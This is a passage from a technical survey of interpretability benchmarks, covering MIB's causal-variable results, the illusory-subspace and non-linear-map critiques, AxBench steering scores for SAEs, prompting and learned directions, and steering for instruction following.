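The best-layer scores for the letter are almost uninformative. The activation at the last token of the last layer determines the next word, so swapping all of it is bound to carry over the letter. The average across layers is more informative, and DAS does well on it because it isolates the letter in nearly every layer. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the token positions tested is the correct letter itself, where the letter is available from the start.

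Position is a better test because the model never has to output it. DAS beat the full swap by 31 points on average and by 23 at the best layer. In Gemma-2, DAS isolated position in the middle layers, at the token of the correct letter and then at the final token, as one would expect if the model finds the right option before looking up its letter. But a featurizer isn't always necessary. In Qwen-2.5, swapping the whole activation at the best layer scored 99% on position.

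A score averaged over layers depends on how many layers represent the variable as well as on the quality of the method. If a model computes the position halfway through its layers, the variable doesn't exist in the early layers, and even a perfect method would fail there. The average is therefore safer for comparing methods on the same model and variable than for comparing variables.

SAE latents did worse than plain neurons in every column. On Gemma-2 the gap was smaller for continent and language, where the latents were a point ahead at the best layer, but larger for country. The latents may do worse because the part of each activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its value from the base input in these experiments, so the swap can't transfer any information about the variable in that part. The result covers only two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

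On the RAVEL country attribute, every method except DAS scores close to the 50% baseline for doing nothing, and DAS averages only 58%.

The indirect object task has a different score. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2023) had found four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that make the repeated name less likely, using both its position and its identity. Mueller and colleagues modelled the model's preference for the correct name as

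0.048 + 2.005 · P + 0.768 · T

where P (position) and T (identity) are normally 1 and become −1 when a swap reverses that signal. The score is the mean squared error of this prediction, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, against 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole heads.

An error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4, which is almost as large as the 1.5 change in preference expected from reversing the identity signal. Reversing position should change the preference by 4.0, so the evidence for position is stronger. Some of the error may be ordinary variation between sentences, which no featurizer could remove.

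### Why addition failed

Half the addition pairs use a random counterfactual, which has the same carry as the base about half the time. The other half use one chosen to have a different carry. A feature with no effect would therefore score about 25%. On Gemma-2, every method averaged between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues treat as chance.

Llama-3.1 seems more promising, with 65% for DAS at the best layer, but the chosen pairs have a flaw. In one pair, the base is 17+75 and the counterfactual is 11+71. Removing the carry from 17+75 changes the answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to 11+71. A feature that holds the tens digit of the answer would therefore pass this test without representing a carry.

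Random pairs can distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the answer. Replacing the carry in 17+25 with the one from 30+47 should give 32, but replacing the tens digit would give 72. DAS failed on the random pairs, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that it had probably found the tens digit. A method that passed every chosen pair and failed every random one would score 50%, so the scores in the table are weak evidence for a carry.

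The failure has several possible explanations. The models may not use a carry. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) argue that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics". A carry might also exist in a form that no linear subspace captures, as Csordás and colleagues (2024) found for sequences stored in recurrent networks. The experiments searched only the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, so they could have missed a carry stored at another token. Tokenization may matter too, since Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as one token while Gemma-2 reads each digit separately. The track assumes that the hypothesised variable exists somewhere in the model, so a low score could result from either a poor method or a wrong hypothesis.

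### A hypothesis that holds for some inputs

A middling score can also come from a feature that encodes only part of the variable. Li and colleagues show this with a version of GPT-2 Small trained on a logic puzzle. The answer is "true" if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 holds. Each condition holds half the time. DAS found a feature for the answer with an IIA of about 78%, so the feature looks like a noisy version of the right variable.

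When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, they found that the feature worked on inputs where conditions 1 and 2 did not both hold. On those inputs, condition 3 alone determines the answer, so a feature for condition 3 can be mistaken for a feature for the answer.

The arithmetic fits this explanation. Suppose the feature carries only condition 3. If that condition holds in the counterfactual input, which happens half the time, the swap correctly produces "true". If it doesn't, the swap gives the predicted answer only when the two inputs match on whether conditions 1 and 2 both hold, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%.

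### Featurizers trained with a non-linear step

MIB's organizers hoped that more complex featurizers would find what the baselines missed. Arad and colleagues report that only one team entered the causal variable track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition on MIB. The team submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small MLP and a tanh function, which squashes each value to between −1 and 1. The other, called "orthogonal", uses only the tanh.

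These are the results on Llama-3.1, again as the layer average and the best layer:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 / 83 | 58 / 64 | 63 / 70 | 54 / 65 |
| Orthogonal | 84 / 89 | 70 / 79 | 72 / 79 | 53 / 65 |
| MLP and tanh | 83 / 89 | 70 / 78 | 72 / 79 | not submitted |

The gains on RAVEL were substantial, especially for country. They were small on the color questions, where the MLP version raised the average for position from 77% to 81% on Llama-3.1 and from 78% to 81% on Qwen-2.5. Scores on addition did not improve, but the team submitted only the simpler method for it, so the idea of a non-linear carry remains largely untested.

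The extra flexibility of the MLP probably doesn't explain the gains on RAVEL, since the tanh alone did just as well. Arad and colleagues also say the MLP version applies its non-linear step only during training. If the swaps at test time use an ordinary linear map, the training procedure found a better subspace of the kind DAS already looks for. Arad and colleagues still want more controls to show that the features belong to the model and that the featurizer hasn't learned the variable itself.

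### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

The case for such controls comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which proves that if the map from activations to features can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

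If every input produces a unique activation, a complex enough map can identify the input from the activation, assign it the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and place that value in its own coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can produce an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. IIA is then 100% even if the network doesn't contain the algorithm, because the map contains it.

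Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used the indirect object task and Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. Their hypothesised variable was the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. With rotations, the maps DAS uses, IIA roughly followed the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

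Flexible maps can also remove the differences between layers that suggest where a variable is. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first two. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three.

This objection has limits. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low. For one hypothesised algorithm for the small network, IIA also stayed near 50% with every map, apparently because the non-linear map was too small.

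Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, and MIB's private test set for the indirect object task includes them. However, nobody entered a featurizer for the indirect object task in the shared task. Another control is to fit the same featurizer to an untrained copy of the model, where a high score would show that the featurizer can supply the variable by itself.

Restricting the search to rotations also helps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly, but they say they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps in general. In their experiments, the IIA of rotations sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn some of the task.

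### The dispute over illusory subspaces

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises an earlier objection that applies to linear subspaces. It describes a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so the network returns x. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal.

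With 1 as the base input and 5 as the counterfactual, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes both of their values by the same amount, turning (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried x. But only the first of these two neurons differed between the inputs, and the swap used that difference to activate the second, which is normally silent. Swapping either neuron alone would have left the output at 1.

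Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to find a direction for name position in the hidden neurons of one MLP layer, and another in the running sum that passes between layers. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference is gone on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
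|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output eliminated most of this effect. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer's hidden activations are disconnected in this way, so DAS has many to use in such combinations. The direction in the running sum kept most of its effect in the same test.

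Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The toy network shows why the definition is open to dispute. Its three neurons are only one way of describing the hidden layer, and after a suitable rotation, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, but argue that real transformers are different because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP layer and the running sum. The alternative is that the MLP layer holds two representations of name position that normally cancel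 out. They think this unlikely, because their results suggest that similar directions exist in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

Most of MIB's causal variable experiments intervene on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. The direction they found in the MLP layer also scores low on IIA, because swapping it flipped only 4.2% of predictions. The risk is greater for methods that search inside MLP layers or score partial changes in preference. Researchers using those methods can check for the illusion by repeating the swap without the disconnected part.

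## AxBench, a test of adding a concept to an answer

RAVEL and MIB test interventions that should change a short answer exactly as the hypothesis predicts. Researchers also intervene on activations to change the content or tone of longer text, where no single output is correct. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) has two tasks for this setting. In concept detection, a method has to identify whether a text contains a given concept. In steering, it has to make a model express the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. The benchmark compares interpretability methods with the two ordinary ways of controlling a model, prompting and finetuning (further training on examples).

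### Five hundred labels and 144 examples each

The concepts are labels of SAE latents from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of what latents respond to. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, wrote the labels. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, which were layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They used the instruction-tuned version of both models. Typical concepts are "references to rental services and associated equipment", "terms related to root in mathematical contexts" and "biographical information about a person".

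Each concept comes with 144 training examples, half of which contain it. For the positive half, GPT-4o-mini classifies the concept as text, code or math, then writes answers that include the concept to 72 instructions of that genre. For the negative half, the model that the methods will later steer writes ordinary answers to instructions from all three genres. All concepts share these negatives, which keeps the data cost below a cent per concept.

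The test set for detection has about 72 examples per concept and, unlike the training set, includes hard negatives. GPT-4o-mini makes these by listing words related to the concept, looking for a second, unrelated meaning of each word, and writing answers that use the word in that sense. For the concept about mathematical roots, a hard negative might mention the roots of a tree. A detector that only looks for the word "root" would give it a high score.

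Without the hard negatives, a detector could use two other shortcuts. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a detector could learn to recognise which model wrote the text. For a coding concept, all the positive examples answer coding instructions but only 15% of the negatives do, so a detector could learn to recognise answers to coding instructions instead of the concept.

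### Detection and steering compared

The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2. Detection scores below are averages over the four places, and the steering columns give scores for the two layers of each model.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average |
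|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | tells a language model what to look for or write about | 0.929 | 0.698 / 0.731 | 1.075 / 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | learns edits to the prompt's activations at four layers | – | 0.701 / 0.722 | 0.777 / 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | retrains all the weights (20 concepts only) | – | 0.637 / 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | trains small matrices that are added to the weights | – | 0.637 / 0.641 | 0.602 / 0.580 | 0.615 |
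| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.633 / 0.509 | 0.630 / 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.297 / 0.178 | 0.322 / 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | uses the latent that the label came from | 0.695 | 0.177 / 0.151 | 0.191 / 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | uses the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.166 / 0.132 | 0.186 / 0.143 | 0.157 |
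| PCA | finds the main direction of variation among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.107 / 0.083 | 0.128 / 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | learns a direction that classifies tokens | 0.940 | 0.095 / 0.091 | 0.108 / 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | learns a vector that makes the positive answers more likely | 0.912 | 0.072 / 0.001 | 0.024 / 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | counts words | 0.914 | – | – | – |

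Difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 tie for first place in detection, with no statistically significant differences between them. The word counter at the bottom, which doesn't use activations, scores 0.914. Most of these concepts can therefore be detected from vocabulary alone, and a high detection score is weak evidence of what the model represents. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, leaving about 1% positives, the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

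The two SAE rows show that the label is often a poor guide to what its latent detects. The latent that the label came from scores 0.695. Searching the same dictionary for the latent that best fits the training examples raises the score to 0.917.

Better detection does not lead to better steering, though. SAE-A steers slightly worse than the plain SAE, and the linear probe is among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. The adding networks showed the same gap between carrying information and affecting the output.

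Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 with the benchmark to try to close this gap. It trains one direction w both to detect the concept and to produce it. The detection score for a token with activation h is h · w, with negative values set to zero. During training, the method averages the highest detection scores in the text, multiplies w by that average and adds the result to every activation. It then adjusts w to make the answers that contain the concept more likely.

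### How the steering score works

For most of the interpretability methods, steering means adding αw to the activation at one layer, where w is the method's direction and α sets the strength. The best strength varies by concept, so Wu and colleagues test 14. For each concept, they draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests to chatbots, and generate a reply of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at each strength. They use five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to compute the score. Prompting and finetuning have no strength to choose, so these methods are scored once, on the second five instructions.

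GPT-4o-mini uses three separate prompts to score each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it incorporates the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). When Wu and colleagues tried a single prompt, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words related to both the concept and the instruction.

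The score for a reply is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0.

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 score 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. The score penalizes imbalance because answering the instruction and including the concept are each trivial alone. A model unaffected by the steering will answer the instruction fluently, and a model under very strong steering will write only about the concept. In the experiments, stronger steering always lowered the relevance rating.

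Some replies from Gemma-2-9B illustrate the scale. The instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences".

| Method | Reply | C, I, F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | compares natural selection to an artist chiseling a sculpture, then explains it with birds' beaks | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| SAE | reports that natural selection was "a resounding success" with excellent participation | 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
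| ReFT-r1 | describes birds in a meadow at sunset and barely mentions evolution | 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| ReFT-r1, weak steering | explains natural selection through a playground game | 0, 2, 1 | 0 |
| Supervised steering vector | strings together words such as "friends" and "happy" without grammar | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

A reply can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and it scores 0 if any of its three ratings is zero. The SAE average of 0.165 therefore means that between 8% and 17% of replies scored above 0. For difference-in-means it was between 12% and 24%, and for prompting between 45% and 89%. The methods differ mostly in how often their replies score above 0.

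An intervention that does nothing gets about 50% on RAVEL. On AxBench it should get close to 0, but it may score higher because some concepts, such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities", turn up in almost any text. The original results don't include an unsteered model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 50 concepts in a different set-up, and they scored 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169. These scores can't be compared directly with the original results, but they are uncomfortably close to the SAEs' 0.165, and the methods below the SAEs in the table scored even lower.

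### Prompting first, SAEs far behind

Prompting had the highest average score. It was level with LoReFT on Gemma-2-2B and about 0.3 ahead on Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote a custom prompt for each concept, often with examples of how to include the concept. ReFT-r1 was the only method using a single direction that came near the finetuned models, mainly at the earlier layer of each model.

The paper's title ends with the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Difference-in-means is the most relevant of these baselines here because, like the SAE, it adds one direction at one layer. It scored 0.239, against 0.165 for the SAE. In concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half, it beat the SAE 58.7% of the time, so its advantage is real but modest. ReFT-r1 beat the SAE 81.8% of the time.

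Wu and colleagues checked whether they had used the SAEs badly. Anthropic's researchers usually steer by clamping, which fixes a latent at a chosen strength instead of adding its direction to the activation. Clamping lowered the average to 0.088. Taking the maximum strength of each latent from different data made almost no difference.

### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that SAEs did poorly on AxBench because of which latents it used. Neuronpedia's labels describe the text that activates a latent, but a latent that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. One latent in Gemma-2 activates on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Turning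 up another latent, which promotes the word "hair", made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

To tell the two kinds apart, they multiply the latent's dictionary entry by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they run the model on a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up, and take the token from the list that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, its value is

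(1 − r/V) · p

and the output score is the increase in this value over the run without steering. It takes a single pass through the model and no examples of the concept. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late layers, and few latents had both.

They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
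|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But much of the improvement appears before any filtering. At layer 31, just repeating the experiment raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter added only 0.083. At layer 20, the filter nearly doubled the score.

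Several differences could explain the higher starting point. The repeat used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also averaged each rating over a concept's replies before taking the harmonic mean, which never lowers the score and often raises it. Suppose one fluent reply expresses the concept but doesn't follow the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both replies 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. ReFT-r1 did not get the benefit of any of these changes.

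The filter also removes concepts from the test, while the other methods still had to steer towards all 500. It doesn't help someone who wants a particular concept whose latent has a low output score. The experiment does establish that the output score predicts which latents will steer well, since the unfiltered and filtered rows share the same instructions, judge and arithmetic.

### Replacing the labels

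In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) focused on the labels instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fire on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents with very low output scores, and retained the 50 best matches per forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents and had the replies graded using AxBench's method.

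On several forums, the latents reached the score that AxBench reports for LoRA. Prompting still scored higher, and it also did better than on the original concepts, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than a typical Neuronpedia label. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but nobody trained it on the new tags, so the claim that SAEs match it relies on scores from two different sets of concepts. The ratings for the concept alone are better evidence, because latents and prompting were tested on the same tags. The gap between them was large with Neuronpedia's labels but mostly closed with the new tags.

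Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so good labels seem to explain most of the result. This somewhat conflicts with Arad and colleagues' emphasis on the output score, though a tag that matches many whole posts may already favor latents for broad topics over latents for single words.

Other work in 2026 also treats the choice of latents as the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior are not the best ones for producing it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the dictionary alone to partly predict how hard a latent is to steer with. They measured how close other dictionary entries are to it. The rank correlation reached about 0.55 in absolute value but weakened in deep layers.

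Together, the replies show that the 0.165 score understates what well-chosen SAE latents can do, but they do not show that an SAE will contain a usable latent for a concept picked in advance, which is what AxBench tests.

### Learning to steer from prompting

Methods that learn their directions from examples have improved much faster. These are scores on the layer-20 concepts, most of them collected by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*:

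| Method | Where it intervenes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | one layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Fixed vector that imitates prompting | one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| HyperSteer | one layer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

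*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with AxBench's, introduces RePS. RePS trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Adding the direction should make the model prefer the answer with the concept, and removing it from the activations should make the model prefer the other one. The loss gives extra weight to answers that the unsteered model is unlikely to produce, because a model would not normally mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, for example.

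*HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept and the user's prompt. After training on about 16,000 descriptions, it steered towards descriptions it had not seen better than methods trained on those concepts did. It was still slightly behind prompting on unseen descriptions, although its scores in the table are slightly ahead.

Heyman and Vandeputte started from a question about prompting itself: what does a prompt such as "always mention baseball" do to the activations? They ran the same reply through the model with and without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore computes

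h + α · ReLU(h · w + b) · z

where z is the steering direction and the ReLU term, which replaces negative values with zero, decides from the activation h how strongly to steer at that token. A-PSR does this at every layer and learns w, b and z by imitating the activations of the prompted model. It was the first of these methods to beat prompting clearly on both models. The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, and on Gemma-2-2B the replies became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

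Like difference-in-means, the fixed vector trained to imitate prompting adds a constant direction at one layer, but on Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.903, compared with 0.322 for difference-in-means. So a low score for difference-in-means or an SAE doesn't mean that no single direction could score well. On Gemma-2-2B, however, a vector trained the same way scored only 0.311.

### Costs that the three ratings miss

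The relevance rating is lenient. The judge is prompted to check only whether the reply is related to the instruction "in terms of topic", regardless of how informative it is, so a steered model could explain natural selection wrongly and still get a 2.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering. They applied 23 methods to 500 concepts on the two Gemma-2 models and tested the steered models on general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Some steering methods, including A-PSR, beat prompting on the AxBench score. Any of them that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage on the combined measure of side effects. That measure weights eleven kinds of damage equally, so a user who cares about only one of them could rank the methods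 differently.

Even in AxBench's own ratings, adding more of a concept can make an answer less relevant. In an English test on Gemma-2-2B with 50 concepts, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, while A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. The harmonic mean can be higher for A-PSR because raising a reply's concept rating from 0 to 1 lifts its score above zero, while a drop in relevance from 2 to 1 lowers the score by at most half a point.

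Steering also generalized less well than prompting to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. With most methods, the replies still expressed the concept but were less relevant to the instruction. The loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 under difference-in-means and from 0.11 to 0.20 under prompting. Prompting kept all of its overall improvement, A-PSR kept 92% and difference-in-means kept 46%.

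### Automatic labels, one judge and two small models

The concept list helps SAEs because every concept on it is supposed to have a latent already, which wouldn't be true of a list that users wrote. But it also hurts them because the labels can be wrong. If a label misdescribes its latent, the SAE has to steer with a latent for something else, while every supervised method trains on examples that match the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the poor SAE scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are very fine-grained and aren't organized by subject or level of detail, so the benchmark cannot show whether a method handles a broad trait better than a narrow one.

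GPT-4o-mini writes the benchmark's positive training examples and steering prompts, and also grades the results. Methods that learn from its examples, and prompting too, may therefore reflect how it represents a concept in text and get higher grades as a result. An SAE learns from none of this text. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that clearly matched the concept but still scored 0 for it. In a small trial, Danish students rated replies somewhat more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. The trial showed no clear sign that the model favored one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

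One published sample has ratings that don't seem to fit its text. The reply, produced under strong ReFT-r1 steering, is full of sunshine, picnics and laughter and never mentions evolution. It is captioned as irrelevant, but the ratings beside it are 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance. All three of its ratings match the previous sample's, so this may be a copying mistake rather than an error by the judge.

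AxBench used models with 2 and 9 billion parameters because few models had public SAEs with labels. These models are small by current standards, and their size could affect the ranking, since prompting improved by about half between the two sizes while LoRA and ReFT-r1 did not improve. Wu, Yu and colleagues later tested RePS on Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, where it narrowed but did not close the gap with prompting.

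### Whether a method for understanding should have to beat prompting

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because these models have been trained extensively to follow prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison potentially unfair and describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model. They value steering as a check on labels. If turning up a latent makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence for the label "baseball", even if a prompt would have produced a better essay.

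This argument seems right but incomplete. Losing to prompting counts against a method proposed as a tool for control, as steering often has been, but it is weak evidence about whether the method describes the model correctly. The same argument makes the SAE's low absolute score more of a problem, because turning up the latent usually did not produce the concept in its label. In those cases, the label might still describe what activates the latent, but it doesn't describe the latent's effect on the output.

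Prompting also has weaknesses that AxBench does not test. For example, a user can try to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS to suppress concepts, and it withstood attacks of this kind that defeated prompting. RealControlBench tests a related use of steering, making a model follow instructions.

A high steering score also doesn't prove understanding, because a steered model may produce the right kind of text through unusual activations. Heyman and Vandeputte compared steered activations in Llama-3.2-3B with the same model's activations when a prompt asked for flattery. At the layer where single-layer methods added their vector, the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered model's were. They moved closer in later layers, as the rest of the network partly corrected the disturbance.

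## RealControlBench, a test of obeying an instruction that is not in the prompt

In steering experiments, "instruction following" can mean two things. In AxBench, it means that the reply still addresses the user's request while the experimenter steers something else, and the relevance rating measures this. It can also mean that the steering itself makes the model follow an instruction. For example, a researcher might run a model on questions that end with "Answer in lowercase" and on the same questions without that sentence, then extract a direction from the difference in activations. If the direction encodes the instruction, adding it while the model answers a new question should produce a lowercase answer, even though the prompt doesn't contain the instruction.

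Tests of this second kind rely less on an LLM judge, because a short program can check many of the constraints. They also let researchers compare a low steering score with the score the same model gets when the instruction is in its prompt, which shows how well the model can comply.

### Constraints that a program can check

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used constraints from IFEval, a dataset of requests that come with a program to check the responses. Typical constraints are to answer in JSON, avoid commas or put the whole response in quotation marks. For each constraint, they computed a difference-in-means direction at the last token of the prompt, then added it at one layer and every token position. They adjusted the strength at each token so that the activation's component along the direction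 matched its average on prompts that contained the instruction. They chose the layer using separate prompts.

Without the instruction in the prompt, four small open models met the format constraints about 10% of the time, mostly by accident, as when a short answer happens to have no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering noticeably helped two of the four.

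Increasing the strength of a single "be brief" direction from 0 to 40 gradually shortened one model's plot for a film from 15 sentences to one. But when Stolfo and colleagues extracted a direction from instructions to avoid a certain word, adding it made that word more likely. The direction represented the word mentioned in the instruction but not the prohibition. They made the word less likely by extracting a direction for including it and subtracting that direction instead.

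Steering also did poorly at making a response end with a required sentence. Stolfo and colleagues suggest this was because the sentence differed between prompts, so averaging over prompts blurred it. RealControlBench later tested a single fixed sentence, so that explanation cannot apply to its results.

### Partial compliance with fifteen latents

In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from SAE latents. They phrased each instruction in six ways and in several languages, and selected the 15 latents that activated most consistently when the instruction was present. They added those latents to the activation at the model's last layer. The tasks were translation, summarization and including a keyword.

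GPT-4o-mini graded the replies on two scales. Strict accuracy counts replies that follow the instruction exactly, and loose accuracy counts replies that show some understanding of it. He et al. report strict accuracy above 30% and loose accuracy only slightly below that of prompting. For French translation on Gemma-2-2B, strict accuracy was closer to 25% and loose accuracy was between 64% and 70%.

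Loose accuracy is a generous measure. It counts one reply as a success even though the model announces a French translation and then continues almost entirely in English. This could happen if the intervention only made the model more inclined to write about French. That explanation would fit the choice to intervene at the last layer, after which the model has almost no computation left in which to begin translating. Intervening one layer earlier reduced loose accuracy from 64% to 33%, and at layers before that the model tended to repeat itself.

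Steering with a single latent never produced a French translation, even when the latent responded to text about translation and languages. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five latents, peaked at 15 and declined as the number approached 30. He et al. conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts.

### Reinforcing an instruction that is present

A third line of work leaves the instruction in the prompt and tries to increase the model's attention to it. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) introduced a method called DIRECTER that does this. In an attention head, each token has a key, a vector that helps determine how much attention later tokens give it. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100.

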